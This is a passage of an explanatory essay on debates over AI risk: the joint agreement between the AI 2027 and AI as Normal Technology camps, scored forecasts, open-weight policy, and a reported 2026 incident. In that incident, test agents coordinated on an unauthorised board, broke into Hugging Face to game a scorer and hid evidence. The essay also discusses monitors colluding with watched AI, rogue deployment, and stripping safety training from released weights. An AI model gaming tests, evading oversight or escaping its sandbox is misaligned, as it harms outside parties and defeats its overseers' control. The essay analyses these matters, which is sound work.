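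Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a better AI method changes little until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them and organisations rearrange their work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they think a capable system threatens people only if it also gains power, and they expect organisations can prevent that.

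### How the joint essay came about

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strong disagreements in their predictions about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft of the agreement, based on conversations there and elsewhere, and his five coauthors rewrote it. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, was not a coauthor.

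The eleven points in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* fall into three groups:

| Group | What both teams accept |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists |
| | Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal |
| | AI will soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks |
| | AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade |
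| | AI will matter at least as much as the internet |
| Alignment and control | Alignment is unsolved |
| | AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems |
| Policy | Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial |
| | Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing |
| | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good |
| | A secret intelligence explosion would be bad |

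### Normal until strong AGI

The first two forecasts are conditional concessions, and each team could accept both without changing its own expectations. Suppose, to simplify, that the next decade will be abnormal if strong AGI arrives and normal if it doesn't. The chance of an abnormal decade is then just the chance of strong AGI. Someone who puts that chance at 60 percent and someone who puts it at 2 percent can both sign, and they are still 58 percentage points apart. (I made up these numbers, but the *AI 2027* team does think strong AGI is more likely than not within the decade.)

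The teams could agree about the period before strong AGI because people still limit the pace of work that machines only partly automate. If AI did 70 percent of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would take 30 percent as long, making research about 3.3 times as fast. If AI did 99 percent, research would be 100 times as fast. With complete automation, people would no longer slow research down, although experiments and computing power still might.

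Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their view would be wrong if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but they gave up less than it may seem, because their view already rules that out. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models bigger. They expect it to require long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. It may also be hard to tell whether strong AGI has arrived. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people won't necessarily know whether "AGI" has been built, even afterwards.

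The *AI 2027* team's concession departs further from its earlier writing. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor earlier in 2025, had said that AI appeared to be spreading faster than any previous technology. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that the most aggressive users set the pace, so it matters little that cautious hospitals hold back. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted that AI would continue to spread through the economy fairly gradually until strong AGI. Alexander, whom Narayanan and Kapoor treat as the reply's author, did not sign the joint essay.

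The change is smaller than the two titles suggest, because the reply's case depended mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces being able to adopt AI quickly, even if other organisations lagged behind. The reply acknowledged that industry faced more barriers, but not insurmountable ones.

The joint essay also predicts that automating part of AI research won't speed it up dramatically. That is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's algorithms improve three times as fast before it has strong AGI. The *AI 2027* team partly addresses this in a footnote, saying AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. The teams therefore haven't agreed on exactly when the normal period would end, even though the *AI 2027* team expects the danger to grow fastest at that point.

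### Whether AI is already spreading unusually fast

The teams disagree about the present as well as the future. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish making AI available from getting people to use it in ways that change their work. In AI as Normal Technology, they point out that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

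That figure and the other team's 76 percent can both be right, because "clinical decisions" could cover much more than second opinions on a diagnosis. Neither measures how often AI changed what a doctor did.

Both teams made smaller admissions on this subject. Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the widespread feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but said in September that they had been wrong. They explained that people once had years to get used to a technology while its price fell, but now have to decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as it appears. By their account, Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast that his 2021 forecasts about AI's effects on society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, although they found his technical forecasts "eerily accurate". This supports their claim that AI's technical progress is easier to predict than its effects.

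### High scores and missed flights

Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Conceding this did little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work requires judgement that is harder to test. The *AI 2027* team agrees that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but considers it smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The team sees benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate that research.

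In return, the *AI 2027* team accepted that even at the end of 2029, AI might be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. An AI might get lost on the page, fail to book anything and then lie about it. The team expects developers to fix such faults within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the fixes to take much longer.

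All five also said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", because Kokotajlo's median forecast was then 2030.

Neither team conceded anything by comparing AI to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity in the second sentence of their April essay, and by September they complained that only people in the Silicon Valley "bubble" could consider them skeptics. The *AI 2027* team treats the internet comparison as only a lower bound on AI's impact.

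### Misaligned systems that pass their tests

The agreement on alignment is stronger because it doesn't depend on either team's timeline. Both teams say that nobody has solved alignment even for today's systems, and that on the current trajectory AI will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never to give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

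This weakens an argument Narayanan and Kapoor had made in April for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagined someone telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They reasoned that a system would have to behave well in many less important jobs before anyone gave it an important one. But a system whose misalignment doesn't show up in tests could do well in all those jobs and still be given an important one. They had already discussed systems that deliberately behave well until they gain power, and called such deception "a mere engineering problem".

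They could concede this without giving up their main defence, which never depended on systems being well aligned. They want to limit what each system can do, whatever its goals. For example, a system would have access only to what its task requires, and automatic cut-offs would stop it if it crossed a safety threshold. In September they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

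The *AI 2027* team also supports such controls, and said so before the joint essay. In one branch of its scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the team expects controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves, so they expect human overseers to keep up with the systems they control. The AI Futures Project replies that using AI doesn't help the overseers if their AI is misaligned as well. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China use AI systems to defend against each other, and the two systems make a deal with each other.

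Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. If they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if two are AI systems that cooperate with the AI they are supposed to watch, only the third still works, and one in ten gets through. Narayanan and Kapoor would reduce this danger by using simpler, more reliable systems as monitors and by placing many of the defences outside AI. These measures help as long as the simpler systems can understand what the more capable one is doing. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one.

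Both teams also oppose giving current AI autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. The *AI 2027* team, the more worried of the two, adds that people might one day hand over important decisions to systems they have rigorously shown to be safe.

### Whether the risk is too speculative

The joint essay doesn't settle how much weight policymakers should give to catastrophic misalignment. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor had called it a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements removed most of the doubt. They didn't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observations probably wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about how events will unfold.

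The AI Futures Project objected that the risks from AI and nuclear war differ only in degree. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. The middle half of Metaculus estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Facts known only inside a government, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change those estimates a great deal.

The team added that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions, and that waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. The example shows that a speculative risk can still require an early decision. One example can't show how often speculative warnings come true, and the team also mentioned a false alarm, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

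### What the teams asked governments to do

Neither team had to concede much to agree on transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, as policies that would help whichever team turned out to be right. The *AI 2027* team had noted that many of these recommendations matched its own, and called the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Narayanan and Kapoor did go a little further than they had in April, when they mostly wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. They now agreed that independent auditors should regularly evaluate advanced systems while companies are still training them.

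The side that fears superintelligence also wants AI to spread through the economy. In AI 2027, the greatest danger develops inside OpenBrain, which keeps its most capable models to itself. Ordinary use of weaker AI brings immediate benefits, teaches people about its risks, and gives defenders better tools.

The last agreement moved Narayanan and Kapoor furthest on policy. In April they had written that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to its impact. In the joint essay they accepted that rapid, secret AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, though they still expect a lack of real-world data, among other things, to hold it up. Both teams object to the secrecy because it prevents oversight and coordination. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's older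 view, because institutions can't prepare for the deployment of something they don't know exists. But they now want governments to watch for a danger that begins before deployment.

The joint essay, including its eleven points, takes no position on the policies on which the two views conflict. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended open-weight models and more competition between developers, while admitting that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They had also rejected attempts to limit who can build powerful AI, for example through licences or export controls.

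### Why neither team moved to the middle

Narayanan and Kapoor think a position halfway between the two forecasts would probably be inconsistent. In AI as Normal Technology, they explain that the teams disagree about how technology changes society, so someone who takes a date from one forecast and an effect from the other may combine claims that can't both be true. They conclude that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

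Narayanan and Kapoor give their exchange with Alexander as an example. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. Alexander answered that there was no reason to expect evolution in the African savanna to have produced perfect forecasters. They felt he had missed their point, because they think human ability comes mostly from tools and training rather than biology.

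But part of his reply does answer them. He pointed out that forecasting had improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers identified superforecasters and then found better ways to combine their predictions. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were already near the limit. This record is a reason to doubt that the best teams have reached the limit, though it doesn't show how much improvement is still possible.

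They disagree in a similar way about recursive self-improvement. Alexander considers it the central question, while Narayanan and Kapoor say their view doesn't depend on it, because AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that AI would take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project agreed that progress would be continuous but suggested that it could still be dangerously fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which "you still wouldn't want to ski down."

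Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a compromise policy would work, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power in those companies. The *AI 2027* team calls this a false choice, because it doesn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone. It prefers international treaties and limits on what companies may do, which it thinks would reduce both dangers.

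### The promised indicators

At the end of the joint essay, both teams said they were working together on measurements that could show in advance which future was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described a related plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field.

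They expect such a threshold to be necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. The most informative measurement may therefore be the delay between when agents cross the threshold and when the way people work visibly changes. If agents became good enough to handle insurance claims and most insurers still relied on human staff ten years later, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while a switch within months would count against them. But *AI 2027* predicts that the decisive change will happen inside AI companies, which have fewer rules and more skill at using AI than any insurer, so a long delay everywhere else would not necessarily refute its forecast.

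## Predictions each side named in advance, and how they stand

Two debaters can both say that AI needs care but mean different things, and no later event will prove either of them wrong. A prediction about a checkable event is better evidence that a dispute is narrowing, because the speaker commits to it before knowing the result. In a June 2023 interview published by The Hub, Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned about AI. LeCun explained why Hinton had changed his mind and why he disagreed with Hinton. He named no event that would change his own view, so his answer can't be tested against what has happened since.

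If both sides thought an event equally likely, its outcome gives us little reason to favour either, even when we can check it. Suppose instead that one forecaster gives an event a 40 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. If it happens, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by four to one.

| Prediction | Who made it | Due | Score in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
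| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | Yudkowsky (at least 16%), Christiano (8%) | 2025 | Met |
| Benchmark scores improve more slowly than they did | Most tournament forecasters | 2024–25 | Failed |
| AI companies' revenue matches *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Early 2026 | Met |
| AI speeds up AI research as much as in *AI 2027* | The same team | Early 2026 | Failed |
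| Today's type of language model disappears | LeCun | June 2028 | Open |
| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks | Both teams in the joint essay | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Both teams | Early 2029 | Open |
| AI still fails at simple errands | Both teams | End of 2029 | Open |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Forecasters in the 2023 collaboration: concerned group (25%), skeptics (1%) | End of 2030 | Open |
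| A developer disables a costly AI system that sought power | Forecasters in the 2023 collaboration: concerned group (30%), skeptics (5%) | 2030 | Unclear |

### Olympiad gold and the benchmarks

In November 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by at least two to one on how fast AI improves. A single event is only modest evidence, and this one doesn't bear on whether AI is dangerous, since both men already feared a catastrophe.

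The 2022 tournament tested people who disagreed about the danger as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and these are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
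| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who also gave much lower estimates of extinction risk, underestimated it more. But the four results aren't independent. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain all of them, so the four together are weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be.

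Elsewhere, the experts were less accurate because they expected faster change. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

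Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This partly supports the skeptics' habit of expecting slow change, but a rule that is usually right about slow-moving quantities may fail in the rare case that worries the other side.

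The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The benchmark results therefore don't show that the skeptics' extinction forecasts are wrong, though they do weaken any skeptical argument that relies on slow progress. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

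### *AI 2027* against its own timetable

In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland compared events with their scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They discussed the result that spring in comments on the blog Second Thoughts. By then AI companies' revenue had passed the scenario's figures, and the most valuable AI companies were worth close to the $1 trillion in the scenario for April.

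The scenario did much worse on how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters more to its argument. The team scored progress there at 17 percent. Kokotajlo explained that the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The speed-up had grown at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland added that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the score comes from comparing one educated guess with another.

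Kokotajlo thinks revenue is good evidence of what AI can really do, since customers pay for work, not test scores. Second Thoughts agreed that the revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but called it very low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest. On that reading, the same figures support both Lifland's view that many businesses are integrating AI quickly and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to usefulness.

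One reader objected that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate forecasts about the first wouldn't show that the second will follow. The objection is fair, but large errors in the first story would still give people less reason to believe the second.

### LeCun's five-year bet

LeCun made one dated prediction in his June 2023 interview. "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear," he said. He meant models that produce text one word at a time, and he thought their replacements might be able to reason and plan.

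The bet runs until June 2028, and about two-thirds of the time has passed. Developers still build their leading systems around language models of this kind, so LeCun needs a rapid change to win. He could claim a partial win if developers attach these models to planners or world models, because he didn't say whether a language model inside a larger system would count as having disappeared.

The result matters for safety because LeCun called these models "intrinsically unsafe" in the same answer. His reason for not worrying was his own solution, the design that nobody had yet built. If companies still rely on language models in 2028 instead of adopting that design, and use them for increasingly important work, the danger he described will remain.

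### Forecasts that both teams share

The two teams made several dated forecasts together in their joint Asterisk essay, so the success of those forecasts wouldn't show which team understands AI better. The forecasts are useful mainly for checking what the teams agree on. If AI transforms the economy before 2029, both teams will have been wrong about the near future, although the *AI 2027* team will be much less surprised.

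Some of the forecasts are also worded too cautiously to be proven wrong. The teams wrote that AI systems "will probably" still fail regularly at tasks people find fairly simple, a forecast that could turn out to be wrong at the end of 2029. But about booking a flight, they wrote only that "none of us would be that surprised" if AI still couldn't do it reliably. Even an AI that booked every flight correctly would not contradict that. Similarly, they say only that it is possible that one system will match experts on every benchmark they list by 2027 or 2028.

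The forecast about science is bolder. The teams expect that in early 2029 people will still do most jobs and AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". But the essay doesn't define "independently". Suppose chemists choose a problem and give an AI system years of their unpublished data, and it proposes an enzyme that nobody had thought of. The teams could disagree about whether this was an independent discovery or a good use of a tool. To avoid that dispute, they would have to agree beforehand on how much help people may give.

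### The crux about copying and shutdown

The most carefully worded prediction comes from the 2023 collaboration, in which 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR. By 31 December 2030, would "the ARC Evals project, or a project with similar objectives," reach a particular conclusion? It would have to "conclude that state-of-the-art AI models have the ability to" do three things:

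1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", which means making detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help;
2. "effectively acquire resources", whether physical or digital, that they need to operate and to copy themselves;
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'", meaning outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators would have to demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and could set their own standard for what counts as effective. If several groups disagreed, a panel would decide what most of them believed.

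The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance. If it happened, that skeptic's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance. That participant's estimate of the risk would stay at 25 percent if it happened and fall to about 23 percent if it didn't, so years of progress without these abilities would be mildly reassuring.

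The institute calculated how the answer would affect each possible pair of opponents. In the pair with the middle result, it calls the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael:

| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

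A positive answer would widen the gap between these two, because it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake. Combining their views puts the chance of a positive answer at about 22 percent, so on average they can expect the gap to shrink by only about one point. This was still among the best questions the participants found for reducing disagreement. Other questions that might seem important did worse, such as whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models, which would change nothing for the median person on each side.

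One skeptic, whom the institute calls James, said he wouldn't be very worried by a positive answer because the models might barely have the three abilities and might never use them to harm anyone, and because the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their defences. Some concerned participants also said a positive answer would slightly reassure them, because it would mean that evaluators were able to find the danger.

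People may not revise their views as they say they will. When concerned participants spent ten minutes imagining two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, their median estimate of existential catastrophe rose to 37 percent. Their median was only 17 percent when they spent about an hour on almost the same question, which was lower than their estimate for a case where no such disasters happened.

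### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them.

OpenAI had been running the agents on a test of hacking skill, each in its own sandbox. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, according to Greenblatt. This led to the break-in, which about 700 agents joined. Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not released, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

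OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in on their own to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that some did want solutions, but more often the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They wrongly believed the scorer would disqualify them for obvious cheating. Many tried to hide the evidence, but Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

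The agents resembled Russell's coffee robot in that they attacked a company without being told to, because it might help them with their task. But they didn't act as if they had a survival instinct. Some recruited other agents to end their own runs deliberately, so that the group could learn how the scorer responded. Instrumental convergence can account for this, since in that theory survival is a means that an agent will give up when something else serves its goal better.

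OpenAI later said at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had used such message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators didn't check either claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in from their investigation, so their report can't show how hard the agents were to stop.

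### Whether the attack meets the crux

The attack doesn't meet the 2023 crux as written, because the crux requires evaluators to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, and the investigators didn't conclude this. The agents did obtain data and login details they weren't supposed to have, which is some evidence of the second ability. But the investigators describe existing agents joining a shared effort, not agents planning to copy themselves, and they don't report that any agent resisted an attempt to switch it off.

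METR had come closer to addressing the third ability a few months earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could carry out a rogue deployment, in which agents operate without the company's permission. METR concluded, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, that the agents of that period couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

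That is evidence against answering yes to the crux, but only for the agents of early 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", so the question stays open until the end of 2030.

The collaboration also asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The July attack comes closer to meeting this condition. The listed examples of such behaviour include hacking without human direction, which the agents did. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, but that isn't clearly the same as disabling a system. If the answer were yes, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would be 30 percent, and the skeptics' would be 0.2 percent.

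The institute foresaw that people might interpret the same question differently. Asked about AI resisting shutdown, people who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine a machine defying governments, while those who don't may imagine a minor event that technically satisfies the wording. The attack can support either reading, since hundreds of agents did real harm to an outside company, but they did it to score well on a test.

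### What the debaters said afterwards

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Each group also thought it would learn a lot if its own experts changed their minds, so those experts' reactions to the attack matter.

In October 2026, LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction and said that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity. The attack doesn't refute either statement. But in 2023 he had told The Hub that engineers would keep early machines in a sandbox and turn them off when necessary, and the agents in this attack escaped their sandbox. He could reply that people survived the failure and can learn from it, as his plan requires. Tegmark objected in Toronto that learning from failures stops working once a failure is too large to survive.

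The attack also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controlling AI without aligning it isn't particularly hard. OpenAI, a leading AI company, failed to keep hundreds of agents from attacking outsiders. The investigators didn't examine its safeguards, so it isn't clear whether good controls failed or the company hadn't used them. If it hadn't, Narayanan and Kapoor could still claim that control is technically easy, but they would have to explain why a company with so much expertise hadn't managed it.

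According to The Decoder, METR, which is among the concerned, responded to the attack by asking companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including how training produced the behaviour. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, so the attack fitted its earlier warnings. Hubinger's September estimate of more than 10 percent also came after the attack, but without an earlier figure from him it can't be counted as a revision.

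None of these statements credits the attack with a change of mind. Marcus raised his estimate to 3 percent a year before the attack, in response to events at xAI. The collaboration's skeptics had named a clearer signal, a new survey in 2030 in which the tournament's median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5 percent or more. Even then, the median skeptic would raise their estimate only to 1 percent.

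## How the dispute moved into open weights, regulation and the pace of development

The attack on Hugging Face changed companies' plans more than it changed anyone's published estimate of the risk. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the industry to slow down. Skeptics could support or oppose either step without changing their P(doom), because the choice of how to respond to a danger depends on more than how likely it is.

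People who accept some danger can still disagree about how large it is, who has to prove their case, and which mistakes can be undone. Suppose a company has finished a model that would bring the public 10 units of benefit, but there is a small chance that releasing it would also do 1,000 units of harm. The company could first test it for a year, which would reduce the benefit to 8 units but reveal any danger in time.

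| Chance that the model is dangerous | Can the company recall it? | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No | 5 | about 8 |
| 0.1% | No | 9 | about 8 |
| 0.5% | Yes, which limits the harm to 50 | 9.75 | about 8 |

If a release can't be recalled, testing becomes the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 0.2 percent. Two people who put that chance at 0.1 and 0.5 percent would both count as skeptics, yet they should want opposite policies. If nobody can show which of them is right, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on governments that want to restrict people, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted companies to show that powerful systems were safe.

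The example treats a year's delay as a small loss, which some patients would dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Delay can also do permanent harm, so a preference for reversible mistakes doesn't always favour waiting.

### The case for open weights, and against it

A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the model later, but outside researchers can examine it, and other businesses can adapt it and run it on their own computers. They may still lack the training data and code, so an open-weight model isn't necessarily open-source. Release also limits how much power a few companies can gain from controlling the best AI.

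LeCun cares most about that last benefit. He expects people to get much of their information through AI assistants, and he doesn't want a handful of companies to decide what those assistants say. On 22 November 2026 he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* notes that printers in Aleppo were already using Arabic type in 1706 and that historians question some accounts of the ban.

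Amodei had explained his worry about open weights to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off a customer, or change what the model will do. Once the company releases the weights, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands."

Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its developers trained it to, and anyone who has the weights can train it again on examples in which it complies. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

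Amodei denies wanting a ban. NDTV reports that in July 2026 he said Anthropic had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In 2023 he had told the senators that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. He and LeCun therefore agree about weak models but disagree about which stronger models, if any, should be kept from open release. LeCun's suspicion has some basis, though, because a law can rule out open release without mentioning it. For example, a law requiring every developer to be able to switch off every copy of a powerful model would make it illegal to publish that model's weights.

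Bengio's position is closer to Amodei's. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he wrote that he had long promoted open source but that releasing models openly might become too dangerous as they grew more capable. He thought elected governments, rather than company executives, should decide when that point had come.

### The marginal-risk test

In early 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to make this argument less abstract. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asks how much harm an open model adds to what people can already do. An analyst would work through six steps:

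1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much harm such people can do with existing tools.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some, usually the comparison with existing tools. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices provides the kind of evidence the fourth step requires. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, used similar reasoning to recommend that the government monitor open weights for risks but not yet restrict them.

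The test can't settle the dispute alone, partly because its baseline changes whenever a better tool is released. Suppose a regulator allows any model that improves an attacker's chances by no more than 15 percent over the best tool already available. If ten models are released in turn, and each improves those chances by 10 percent over the one before, all ten pass, but together they multiply the attacker's chances by about 2.6. The regulator could instead compare every model with the tools available in a fixed year, but it would then hold the tenth developer responsible for what the other nine had added.

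How much risk open release adds also depends on how well closed models are guarded. If attackers can easily bypass a closed model's safeguards, an open model of equal ability adds little risk.

According to NDTV, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led with more than 100 experts, puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Kapoor and Narayanan inferred from a similar estimate that restricting access to closed models delays the spread of their capabilities by only a few months. Someone more worried could infer that whatever a laboratory's most dangerous model can do this year, a model on a stranger's laptop or rented server may do next year. Both inferences assume that benchmark scores reflect dangerous abilities, but a developer with fewer resources may find it easier to match the scores than the abilities.

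Meta, LeCun's employer until late 2025, did more than any other American company to make open weights respectable. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

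Zuckerberg had already said on Patel's podcast in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible, so his 2025 position was less of a concession to Bengio than it sounds. By 2025 he either thought that condition was closer or was more willing to talk about it. Meta's business had also changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could give its models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. By mid-2025 he was spending heavily to overtake the companies that did, which gave Meta more to lose by publishing its best work.

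### California's SB 1047

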